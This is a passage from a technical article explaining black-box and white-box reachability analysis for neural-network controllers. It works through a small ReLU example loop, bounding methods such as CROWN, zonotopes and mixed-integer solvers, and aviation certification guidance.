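# Black-Box and White-Box Reachability Analysis of Neural-Network Controllers

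## Neural-network controllers and what a proof of safety requires

A neural-network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system by turning measurements, such as position and speed, into commands, such as an acceleration. Engineers have trained such networks to keep cars apart, fly quadrotors and advise pilots on avoiding collisions. The network is a formula built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, but an engineer can learn very little from reading them about what the network will do in a situation nobody has tried.

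Reachability analysis can provide a safety guarantee. It follows a whole set of starting states forward in time, rather than just one as a simulation does, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from them. If that set contains no collision states, no run from those starting states can collide. White-box methods use the network's weights, while black-box methods use only its outputs for chosen inputs. Both require the same description of the system and the same standard of proof.

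### The loop between plant and network

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, and equations of motion describe how the state changes under a given action. The methods assume someone has written these equations down. The network usually runs on a digital computer, so it acts at intervals. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) models a network that reads the state and computes an action, which stays constant until the next reading.

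In a closed loop, the plant and the network act on each other at each step. Open-loop analysis studies the network alone. This is enough to show that a little noise in a picture doesn't change an image classifier's answer, but not to show where a car ends up, because the car's next position depends on the network's action and the next action depends on that position.

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case and one of 12 benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, whose latest results appear in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. One car follows another, and the state holds the position, speed and acceleration of each. Every 0.1 seconds, a small network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the rear car's speed, the gap, the difference in speed and two driver settings, and outputs an acceleration for the rear car. The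 front car brakes suddenly, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. A proof has to cover every combination of starting positions and speeds, where the front car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road, the rear car starts 10 to 11 metres along it, and the speeds vary slightly.

A much smaller loop has the same structure and is easy to work by hand. Its state is a single number x, its plant is

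x_next = x + 0.5u,

and its network has two ReLU neurons:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

When x is positive, the first term is zero and the second contributes −x, and when x is negative, the roles are reversed. So u always equals −x, and the network moves x halfway to zero at each step. The starting states are all the numbers in [−1, 1].

### Reachable sets and specifications

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from a given set of initial states. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define it by recursion. Write X₀ for the initial states, Rₖ for the reachable set after k steps, and F(x) for the result of one step of plant and network together. Then

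R₀ = X₀ and Rₖ₊₁ = { F(x) : x in Rₖ }.

In the small loop R₁ is [−0.5, 0.5], R₂ is [−0.25, 0.25], and so on.

A specification defines correct behaviour. A safety specification names a set of unsafe states and requires that no reachable set intersect it. A reach-avoid specification also names a goal that the system must reach. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines reaching the goal so that different starting states may arrive at different times, but it checks a stricter condition, which requires the whole computed set to lie inside the goal at a single step. With the goal [−0.1, 0.1], the small loop meets this condition at step four, when its reachable set has shrunk to [−0.0625, 0.0625].

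The proof applies to a model of the plant, so its value for the real plant depends on how accurate the model is. Where wind or noise matters, the equations include a disturbance term that can take any value in a stated range. The competition's unicycle benchmark, for instance, allows an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration, and a proof covers only errors up to that size. Sets computed only at the readings also do not rule out that the plant hits an obstacle between them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove statements about a step-by-step map. They state that extending these to continuous motion would require a bound on the error of the numerical integration and then another enclosure for the times inside each step.

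### What simulation can and cannot show

The obvious way to check a controller is to run it many times. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, acknowledge that industry does this widely because sampling scales well and works on almost any system, before they turn to methods that give guarantees. A single run that hits an obstacle disproves the safety claim, but a million runs that miss it don't prove the claim, because they cover at most a million starting states and even the interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many.

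A small change to the network makes the difficulty concrete. Add three neurons that compute

b(x) = 20 ReLU(x − 0.7) − 40 ReLU(x − 0.75) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.8),

and let u = −x + b(x). The new term is a triangular bump. It is zero up to x = 0.7, climbs to 1 at 0.75, falls back to zero at 0.8 and stays there, so outside that narrow strip the old and new networks agree. At x = 0.75 the action is now 0.25 where it used to be −0.75, and the next state is 0.875 where it used to be 0.375. The exact next set stretches from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.5, 0.875].

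Suppose x must lie within [−0.6, 0.6] after one step. The original loop satisfies this requirement, but the bump version violates it. If we test the bump version from 21 evenly spaced starting points (−1, −0.9 and so on up to 1), all 21 runs halve x as in the original loop, because the bump lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and is zero at both. A finer grid would detect this bump but miss a narrower one, and we can't tell from the outputs alone how fine the grid must be.

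The failure is harder to see in longer runs. Each reachable set still covers the whole strip from 0.7 to 0.8, so the next set always extends to 0.875. But after five steps, only about one starting point in 22,000 is still above 0.6.

Researchers call the search for a failing run falsification. It is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none guarantees nothing, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A simulator rounds its numbers and moves through time in approximate steps, so a run that narrowly meets the specification can appear to violate it. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, first simulates random runs. When one breaks the specification, CORA computes it again with guaranteed bounds because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound".

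### Over-approximation, soundness and completeness

In general, no method can compute the exact reachable set of a nonlinear plant, so reachability methods compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may contain others. The guarantee holds at every step by induction. The computed set at step zero is the starting set itself. If the computed set at one step contains every reachable state, and the method encloses everything the loop can do in one step from that set, then the next computed set also contains every reachable state. The difficulty is in handling a single step correctly for a whole set of states at once.

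This method can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the computed sets miss the unsafe region, the real ones do too, but if a computed set touches the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never enters. Xie and Alanwar's procedure therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and it can return UNKNOWN for both unsafe systems and safe ones with loose enclosures.

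Tools that also look for failing runs have a third answer, falsified. In the 2026 competition CORA verified 14 of 23 benchmark instances, falsified seven and left two unknown. (One of the 14, a pole balanced on a cart, passed only from a smaller set of starts than the benchmark prescribes.)

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case as safe or unsafe. No method can be complete for closed loops in general, because the reachability problem is undecidable, but completeness is a realistic aim on restricted problems. In practice, sound methods differ mostly in how far their computed sets extend beyond the states the system can actually reach.

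### Why the computed sets swell

Each step starts from the set that the previous step computed, extra states included. Small errors therefore tend to grow.

The simplest mistake is to bound the network and the plant separately. In the small loop, x lies in [−1, 1], and the network's output also ranges over [−1, 1]. Treating these ranges as independent gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state x + 0.5u, but the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The extra width comes from pairs that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 1, since the network outputs −1 at x = 1.

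Repeating the calculation from [−1.5, 1.5] gives [−2.25, 2.25]. The computed set grows by 50% at each step, while the true set shrinks by 50%. After ten steps, the computed bounds are about ±58 and the true bounds are about ±0.001. The loop is stable, but the analysis cannot rule out that it diverges. The analysis also cannot distinguish the original network from the one with the bump, because both networks' outputs over [−1, 1] fill the same interval.

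Everett and colleagues find this flaw in earlier methods, which bounded the possible actions and then applied the extreme ones from every state. Their method bounds the action by linear functions of the network's input, which preserves the action's dependence on the state. In the small loop, this means keeping the formula u = −x instead of the interval [−1, 1]. Substituting it into the plant gives 0.5x and the exact answer. Kochdumper and colleagues get a similar effect by representing the sets of states and actions with shared variables, so that a change in one carries over to the other.

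The shape of the stored set is another source of error when the state has more than one number. Programs store sets in simple forms, often boxes with sides parallel to the axes, but the true set rarely stays a box. Enclosing it in a new box at each step adds extra points, and the resulting growth is called the wrapping effect. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, illustrates it with a step that rotates the plane by 45 degrees. If the initial set is the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, one rotation stands it on a corner, with its corners about 1.41 from the origin along the axes. The smallest upright box around it is therefore √2 times as wide as the original square, and the next step rotates and encloses that larger box. After eight steps, a full circle, the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth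 occurs even though the example has no network, rounding or error in the equations.

The wrapping effect matters in practice because vehicles turn. The method of Akinwande and colleagues reports its sets as upright boxes, and it took 79.1 seconds to verify the unicycle benchmark in discrete time. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, took 13.3 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect is the likely reason for the difference, since the set rotates as the heading changes. The one-dimensional loop has no wrapping effect because a continuous step always maps an interval to an interval, so all of the excess in [−1.5, 1.5] comes from ignoring how the action depends on the state.

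In a realistic loop the method also has to approximate the network and the plant, and those errors compound too. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) tracked these errors on a two-variable system that starts in a square 0.2 wide. They used Polar, a tool that replaces the network and the plant with polynomials and surrounds each polynomial with an error band. From the third step to the fourth, the network's band grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47 and the plant's from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the error came from approximating the network.

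Tian and colleagues chose the case to motivate their own rival method, and other controllers may well give less extreme results. But a spacecraft-docking benchmark in the competition seems to show much the same problem. CORA's simulated runs seem stable while its computed set explodes, and after 95 seconds the result was "unknown".

The usual cure is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Go back to the small loop and keep treating x and u as independent. Cutting [−1, 1] into n equal pieces gives next sets that together fill

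[−0.5 − 1/n, 0.5 + 1/n].

With one piece, the bound is ±1.5, as before. With ten pieces, it is ±0.6, which proves that x stays within [−0.6, 0.6] after one step. With the bump, the piece containing 0.75 fails the check however small it is, and a single run from 0.75 is a counterexample.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. It splits any piece it cannot yet settle and stops when every piece has passed or one has produced a failing run. Kochdumper and colleagues describe it as a common way to achieve complete verification of neural networks in isolation. Akinwande and colleagues extend it to the closed loop, where they can also split the sets at intermediate steps.

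How a method splits the problem matters as much as how long it runs. After one step, x lies within [−0.5, 0.5], but bounding x separately on n pieces of the input interval cannot prove this for any finite n, because the 1/n error never reaches zero. Splitting by which neurons are active does prove it. On [0, 1] only the second ReLU is active, so the network reduces to u = −x, and substitution gives exactly [0, 0.5]. The other half of the interval works the same way.

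## What black-box and white-box access mean

The 21 test runs missed the bump in the modified network, but anyone who has that network's weights can find it by reading the formula, which contains the numbers 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. What an analyst can prove depends on their access to the network. The methods assume at least four kinds of access, although the labels "black-box" and "white-box" suggest only two. Each method also makes a separate assumption about how much the analyst knows about the plant.

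### Four kinds of access to the network

An analyst with query access can choose an input, run the network on it and read the output, repeating this up to a query limit. For example, querying the original small network at x = 0.5 returns −0.5, but this result doesn't constrain the network's output at 0.6.

Some methods combine queries with a guarantee about the network, usually a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change of input. If someone guarantees that the constant is 1, the same single query shows that the output at 0.6 lies between −0.6 and −0.4. The guarantee has to come from outside the queries, for instance from a person who has examined the weights or from a training procedure that enforces the limit. Any proof that relies on the guarantee is invalid if the guarantee is wrong.

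White-box access means knowing a network's weights and architecture. Tian and colleagues also include its activation functions, such as ReLU. Many tools handle only some activation functions, so an analyst who knows every parameter of a network could still have no suitable tool. In 2022, the verification tool Sherlock worked only on ReLU networks, while Verisig 2.0 didn't support ReLU.

The border between white-box and query methods is not sharp either. Tian and colleagues count the tool ReachNN* as white-box. But *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) says that it approximates a Lipschitz-continuous network with polynomials, so the main internal information it needs seems to be an estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

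Being able to change the network is also a kind of access. Before training, Tian and colleagues insert a layer between the input and the first hidden layer. It replaces each state with the grid box that contains it, so the network must give the same action for every state in a box. They freeze this layer and train the rest as usual. Their tool, BBReach, then queries the trained network for one action per box, without using the weights.

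They call this the first black-box reachability analysis for such systems, which fairly describes the analysis itself. But the method requires a specially built network, so an outsider can't use it on a finished, ordinary one, however many queries the owner allows.

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) make a milder change by putting a rounding step in front of an already trained network. The network needs no retraining, but whoever deploys it must agree to include the rounding step, because the proof covers only the network with that step.

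### Knowledge of the plant, and other black boxes

BBReach treats the network as a black box but uses the plant's differential equations. Querying the network reveals its action, but not how the plant responds. Even when the network takes the same action throughout a box of states, the analyst still has to enclose all the states the plant can reach from that box. Most methods that query the network need the equations for this reason.

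Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) address the opposite problem in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, where the plant is the black box. They have no equations of motion, only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the state a moment later. They look for the states from which the system will enter a failure set under any controller, rather than starting from a given one.

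For a bicycle-like robot with five state variables, the general method collected 500,000 samples and tried 10,000 random actions for each, which took about five billion simulator steps of 0.001 seconds. It then trained a neural network on the results. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't address a closed network driving a plant with known equations.

Schilling and colleagues use "black box" in a different sense, to describe software. One can analyse a closed loop by chaining two existing programs, one for the plant and one for the network, that each take in a set and return a set. If they exchange only those sets, each is a black box to the other, even though the network program may use every weight. The two programs store sets in different formats, so each conversion loses part of the relationship between state and action, the same loss that spoiled the bounds in the small loop.

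Schilling and colleagues fix this at the interface between the programs. They keep the old description of the state and update only the part that concerns the action. This requires each program to expose its complete description of the set, so they call the programs "almost black-box".

In everyday speech, a black box is a system that nobody understands, so a network remains a black box even after its owner publishes all its weights. Tian and colleagues use this sense in their introduction when they attribute the difficulty of verifying networks to the networks' "black-box nature and lack of interpretability". They then use a second sense when they propose to treat the network as a black-box oracle, meaning something one only queries.

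### Why having the weights is not understanding

Aviation engineers have run into this problem because their procedures assume that people can read the software. In conventional avionics, an engineer can trace a piece of code back to the requirement it implements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that engineers cannot do this with a neural network, because people cannot interpret its weights.

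They give a more telling example from testing. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, which shows them any branches they haven't tried. In a neural network, all the neurons take part in every calculation to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. In the modified small loop, a single run from x = 0 evaluates all five neurons but does not reveal the bump.

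The bump was easy to read off because the network has one input and one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the input at which a neuron switches on depends on the neurons in earlier layers, so the position of a bump may not appear as a number in the network. Different weights can also give the same function. For example, doubling the weights and the constant going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight coming out leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

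A white-box verifier uses the network's weights to calculate bounds on the network's output over a set of inputs. This calculation doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works, so an engineer may be certain from the resulting proof that the car keeps its distance and still not know how the network achieves it.

### Why queries alone cannot prove safety

The bump that the test runs missed is one case of a general argument, which has four premises.

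1. The analyst makes finitely many queries, and the verdict depends only on the inputs chosen and the outputs returned. The analyst may choose each query in the light of earlier answers.
2. The possible starting states fill a continuous region, such as an interval or a box. Finitely many points can't cover it, so some state x* lies in a gap, with no query within some distance d.
3. Nothing the analyst knows rules out a second network that agrees with the first outside the gap and differs from it at x* by any chosen amount h.
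4. Some action at x* would take the plant into an unsafe state.

Suppose the analyst queries a safe network and declares it safe. Now take the second network, with h chosen so that its action at x* is the harmful one. Both networks give the same output at every queried point, so the analyst would have made the same queries to the second network, received the same outputs and wrongly declared it safe. A sound method that has only query access can therefore never return "safe", even when the plant's equations are known exactly. It can return "unsafe" when it finds a failing run, and otherwise only "unknown".

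The second network is easy to build. With one input, it is enough to add

b(x) = (h/d) [ReLU(x − x* + d) − 2 ReLU(x − x*) + ReLU(x − x* − d)].

This is zero outside the gap and equals h at x*. Setting h = 1, d = 0.05 and x* = 0.75 gives the bump from the small loop. With n inputs, the corresponding spike for a positive h is

b(x) = ReLU(h − (h/d)(|x₁ − x₁*| + … + |xₙ − xₙ*|)),

where each absolute value is itself a sum of two ReLUs, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and d is the sum of the distances along the axes. Subtracting the spike lowers the output instead.

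Choosing the queries at random doesn't make the proof valid, because the spike can always be so narrow that a random batch will almost certainly miss it.

If no action the motor can deliver is harmful, the analyst doesn't need to query the network. Suppose the small loop starts with x in [−0.5, 0.5] and the motor can't deliver an action beyond ±0.2. The plant's equation alone then guarantees that x lies within [−0.6, 0.6] after one step, whatever the network outputs.

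Most trained networks may well have no such spike, but the queries haven't established that this one doesn't. Anyone who assumes this in a proof has to give a numerical bound on how steeply the output can change.

### What can supply the missing assumption

A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how steeply a network's output can change. A spike of height h and half-width d has slope h/d, so limiting the slope also limits how far the output can stray between two queried inputs. The bump network's output rises with slope 19 and falls with slope 21, so a guarantee that the constant is at most 1 rules that network out. With such a guarantee, the uncertainty between two queried inputs shrinks as they get closer together.

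A probability distribution over the starting states also helps by allowing a weaker claim. For instance, Chilakamarri and colleagues let the user choose two small numbers, ε and β. With confidence of at least 1 − β, a state drawn from the region they declare safe has a probability of at most ε of being unsafe. This type of guarantee is not strictly sound, because the region can still contain unsafe states in a spike narrow enough to have a probability of at most ε.

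The gaps disappear if the network can receive only finitely many distinct inputs, as in a quantised controller, which rounds each input before passing it to the network. An analyst can then query every possible input, leaving no x* where a second network could differ.

Other knowledge about a function's form can serve the same purpose. For many robots, the equations of motion are linear in the action, and each component of the action has fixed limits. Chilakamarri and colleagues need to know how fast the best available action can move the system away from danger at a given state. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so with two action components they need only four simulator queries per state, instead of the 10,000 random actions the general method tried. The only remaining error in this calculation comes from the simulator's time step and vanishes as the step shrinks.

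The same holds for a network. If the analyst knows that the small network is a straight line on [−1, 1], two queries determine it on that interval. But a ReLU network generally has many linear pieces, and the analyst doesn't know where one ends and the next begins.

### Recovering the weights from queries

Researchers have nevertheless recovered the weights of some ReLU networks from queries alone. An attacker moves along a line through the input space and looks for points where the slope of the output changes, which happens when a neuron switches on or off. With enough of these points, the attacker can work out the weights of the first layer, then those of each later layer in turn. At best, this recovers the weights up to changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights. Early attacks worked on small networks and needed outputs with many digits.

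Query access can therefore become nearly white-box access. An owner who keeps the weights secret but answers unlimited queries with precise numbers may reveal more about the network than intended.

This is of limited use for a proof. In the original small loop, the slope changes of the two neurons both lie at x = 0 and cancel, so no query can distinguish them from a plain −x. This is harmless because the function is the same. In the modified loop, all three slope changes of the bump lie between 0.7 and 0.8, so an attacker who places no query in that interval will wrongly recover −x. Even knowing the exact number of neurons wouldn't help, because three neurons with large enough weights can make an arbitrarily narrow spike.

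A safety proof for the recovered copy applies to the original only if there is a bound on how far the two can differ across the whole region, and proving that bound requires a further assumption. The copy is more useful for finding failures. White-box analysis of the copy can identify a starting state that may lead to failure, and running the original once from that state shows whether it does fail.

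### Who has which access

Developers have full access to the controller, including its weights, training data and code, and they can add a rounding layer or retrain it. Outside evaluators have what the owner chooses to release, which may be a query interface or a file of weights.

Someone with access to a network's weights may not have access to its training data. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used a large table that scored each possible piece of advice, such as a weak left turn, in each of many encounters. Its developers trained small networks to approximate the table, and these networks became public and are now a standard test for white-box verifiers. When Jia and Rinard asked for the training data and source code, the developers said they could not provide them for regulatory reasons and suggested HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative.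 The HorizontalCAS networks take three inputs rather than five, so Jia and Rinard extended the code, generated their own table and trained new networks on it.

With the weights, outsiders could prove properties of the original networks, such as that they advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. But they couldn't measure how closely the networks copy the table, or tell which speeds it lists, which they would need to know to choose a matching rounding step. Jia and Rinard checked only one standard property, on their own substitute networks, because the others fell outside the ranges of the open-source table. One of those requires the aircraft's own speed to be at least 1,145, but the table stops at 200.

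Certifiers see what the applicant submits. The best-documented example in Bezzecchi and colleagues is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an overview of the network's architecture and intended operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list the weights among these materials. On this basis, the FAA agreed to a method for showing compliance. The stakes were low by design, since the pilot always decides and the function has assurance level D, the second lowest of five.

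### What aviation guidance asks for in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA want somewhat different evidence. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. An applicant has to document the data and the training, verify the resulting model on independent data, and quantify how well it will perform on new inputs. Only a developer can produce much of this evidence.

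EASA also wants engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators to have some insight into the design. But EASA concedes in its March 2024 guidance that the learning-assurance process may not make the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network transparent enough.

The FAA has worried that the planned industry standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements, including the expected error, the confidence in an output and the sensitivity to small input changes. An evaluator could estimate most of these by running the model on suitable data. Another of the six is whether the data cover all valid inputs, which an evaluator cannot check without seeing the data.

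The European rules are still in draft. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, a set of specifications for trustworthy AI that it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

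The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are drafting it jointly as ARP6983 / ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and stays fixed once in service, and only functions up to assurance level C. That excludes the two highest levels, A and B, which are for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

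These limits matter for neural-network controllers. A network that copies a table, as in ACAS Xu, is trained by supervised learning, but many others, including those that Tian and colleagues train, use reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

How much an authority may inspect is still decided case by case. In a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that each authority ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence it needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

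EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods, which use mathematical proofs, can help meet some of EASA's objectives, such as showing that a model is stable and robust. The project tried them on a network that estimates the remaining working life of a mechanical bearing, for use in maintenance on the ground. This is an open-loop problem because the estimate has no immediate effect on the bearing.

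## White-box methods: carrying sets through the layers

White-box methods pass a whole set of inputs through a network's layers, rather than one input at a time, and produce a set that is certain to contain every output for inputs in the original set. They differ in how they describe sets and in how they handle the activation function, which usually bends a simple shape into one that the description can't express exactly.

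### Intervals and linear bounds

The method that takes the least computation keeps one interval per neuron. In the small loop, x lies in [−1, 1], so the inputs to the two neurons, −x and x, do too. ReLU maps each input interval to [0, 1], so the difference between the outputs, u, lies in [−1, 1]. The method needs only the smallest and largest values of the activation function on each interval. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, these are the values at the endpoints, because the functions never decrease. But the method passes only a range for u to the plant, so the next set is [−1.5, 1.5], as before.

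Linear bounds also record how u moves with x. They fence each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z ranges over [a, b] with a < 0 < b, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, ReLU is itself a straight line on the interval and no error arises.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is CROWN, the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how CROWN works backwards from the output. In the small loop the output is u = y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(−x) and y₂ = ReLU(x). For an upper bound on u, CROWN replaces y₁ by its upper line and y₂ by its lower line, because y₂ is subtracted. It then writes the inputs of these neurons in terms of the previous layer and repeats the replacement until only x is left. The lines depend on the range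 of each neuron's input, and CROWN finds those ranges by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

On [−1, 1] the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. With α = 0.5 the two bounds are

u ≤ (−0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = −x + 0.5,

u ≥ −0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) = −x − 0.5.

Substituting these bounds into the plant puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the next set is [−0.75, 0.75]. This is still wider than the true [−0.5, 0.5], but splitting the inputs at 0 removes the rest of the error. On each half, neither neuron's input changes sign, so both bounds become u = −x, and the next sets are [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5].

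If both neurons use the same α, the next state lies within ±(1 − α/2), so α = 1 gives the exact answer without any splitting. The bound on the action is ±(1 + α), which is exact at α = 0 but twice as wide as necessary at α = 1. The slope that gives the tightest bound on the action therefore gives the loosest bound on the next state. The α in the verifier's name refers to its search for slopes that tighten the bound on whichever quantity the user specifies.

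Linear bounds look better on the small loop than they would with larger weights. In the version with the bump, weights of 20 and 40 multiply the gaps between the lines. Even with the best slopes, bounds over all of [−1, 1] show only that the next state stays below about 4.8, while its true maximum is 0.875. Also splitting at 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 makes the bounds exact again. On [0.7, 0.75], the action is 19x − 14 and the next state is 10.5x − 7, which reaches 0.875 at x = 0.75.

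α,β-CROWN automates the splitting by branch and bound. One of its rules for choosing where to cut picks the input whose width, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, is largest. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at the same time, and much of the method's practical strength comes from that.

### Zonotopes, star sets and polynomials

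A zonotope is a set of the form

c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, with every ζ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the g's are fixed vectors. Every quantity in the calculation becomes a linear formula in the shared symbols ζ, so two quantities that use the same symbol stay linked. Multiplying by weights only recombines the coefficients, which is exact. At each ReLU whose input can change sign, the method adds a symbol for the error.

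In the example, x = ζ₁. A common rule encloses ReLU between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, or equivalently within ±0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25. The action is then −ζ₁ + 0.25ζ₂ − 0.25ζ₃, which is the same band as the linear bounds give with α = 0.5. Substituting it into the plant gives 0.5ζ₁ + 0.125ζ₂ − 0.125ζ₃, whose range is again [−0.75, 0.75].

Star sets are zonotopes whose symbols must also obey linear inequalities. They can therefore keep all three constraints on a neuron's output y (y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y below the upper line), whereas CROWN can use only one lower line. In the small loop, this triangle of constraints gives both the exact range for the action and the exact next set in one calculation. However, computing any bound from a star set requires solving a linear program. A star-set tool can also split the set where z = 0 and treat each part exactly, but the number of sets may then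 double at every neuron.

Flat-sided shapes follow curves badly, and both plants and smooth activation functions produce curves. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of symbols. In the form Xie and Alanwar use, such a set consists of all points

c + Σᵢ (s₁^E₁ᵢ · … · sₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ tⱼHⱼ,

where the s's and t's range over [−1, 1] and the exponents E are whole numbers. The pair (s, s²), for example, traces a piece of a parabola exactly. The symbols s carry the links between coordinates, while each t stands for a leftover error that appears in only one term. The number of terms grows at every step, so tools regularly merge some of them into a simpler set, at a small loss.

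A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Schilling and colleagues give the example −0.5s² + 3s, with an error of up to 0.1 and s in [−1, 1]. Programs that solve differential equations with guaranteed error bounds have long used Taylor models, which makes them a natural choice for the plant. They can also carry sets through a network if the tool has a polynomial for each activation function and a guaranteed bound on its error.

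The methods need quite different knowledge of the activation function.

| Method | What it keeps | What it needs from the activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range | Smallest and largest value on an interval |
| Linear bounds | A line above and a line below | Two such lines for any interval |
| Zonotopes | A linear formula in shared symbols | A linear formula and a bound on its error |
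| Star sets | The same, with linear constraints | Linear inequalities, or straight pieces for an exact result |
| Polynomial zonotopes | A polynomial in shared symbols | A polynomial and a bound on its error |
| Taylor models | A polynomial and an interval | Derivatives, or another polynomial where there is a kink |
| Exact solvers | The on/off state of each neuron | Straight pieces, as in ReLU |

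α,β-CROWN comes with lines for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and also for multiplication, division, sine and cosine, which are common in plants. Some other tools depend on a special property. Verisig relies on the fact that the sigmoid solves a differential equation, which lets it rewrite a sigmoid network as part of the plant. ReLU has no such equation, and the rewritten system gains dimensions with every neuron.

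### Exact solvers

Exact solvers use no fence around a ReLU. They give each neuron a switch δ that is either 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ bδ, y ≤ z − a(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0, so they reproduce ReLU exactly. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which commercial solvers exist. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle that star sets use. Other exact tools use a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that meet a list of logical and numerical conditions.

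The bump version of the small loop has five neurons, so it has 32 combinations of switches. Only five occur for x in [−1, 1], one for each interval into which the points 0, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 divide that range. Good solvers discard most impossible combinations early, but the count can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the general problem is NP-complete. Li and colleagues, who are promoting a rival tool, add that these solvers make little use of graphics processors. That criticism seems fair.

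Splitting on neurons and splitting on inputs suit different problems. A controller often has only a handful of inputs but hundreds of neurons, so splitting the input box often takes less computation to fix the neurons' states. α,β-CROWN can do either, but for control problems Li and colleagues describe splitting the inputs.

The closed-loop analysis can still be approximate when the network is treated exactly. If the plant's equations contain a sine or a product of two variables, a mixed-integer solver needs piecewise-linear enclosures of those terms, and these introduce approximation error.

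### Joining the network to the plant

Closed-loop analysis requires a tight bound on the control input u that is still expressed in terms of the state x when we substitute it into the plant's equations.

If the plant updates in discrete steps, the simplest solution is to treat it as extra layers of the network. Li and colleagues do this by writing the whole loop as one computation graph, a chart of elementary operations such as additions and ReLUs. In the small loop, CROWN then starts from x + 0.5u instead of u, and it searches for slopes that tighten the bounds on the next state. For longer runs, they repeat the step from the resulting box, which reintroduces the wrapping effect.

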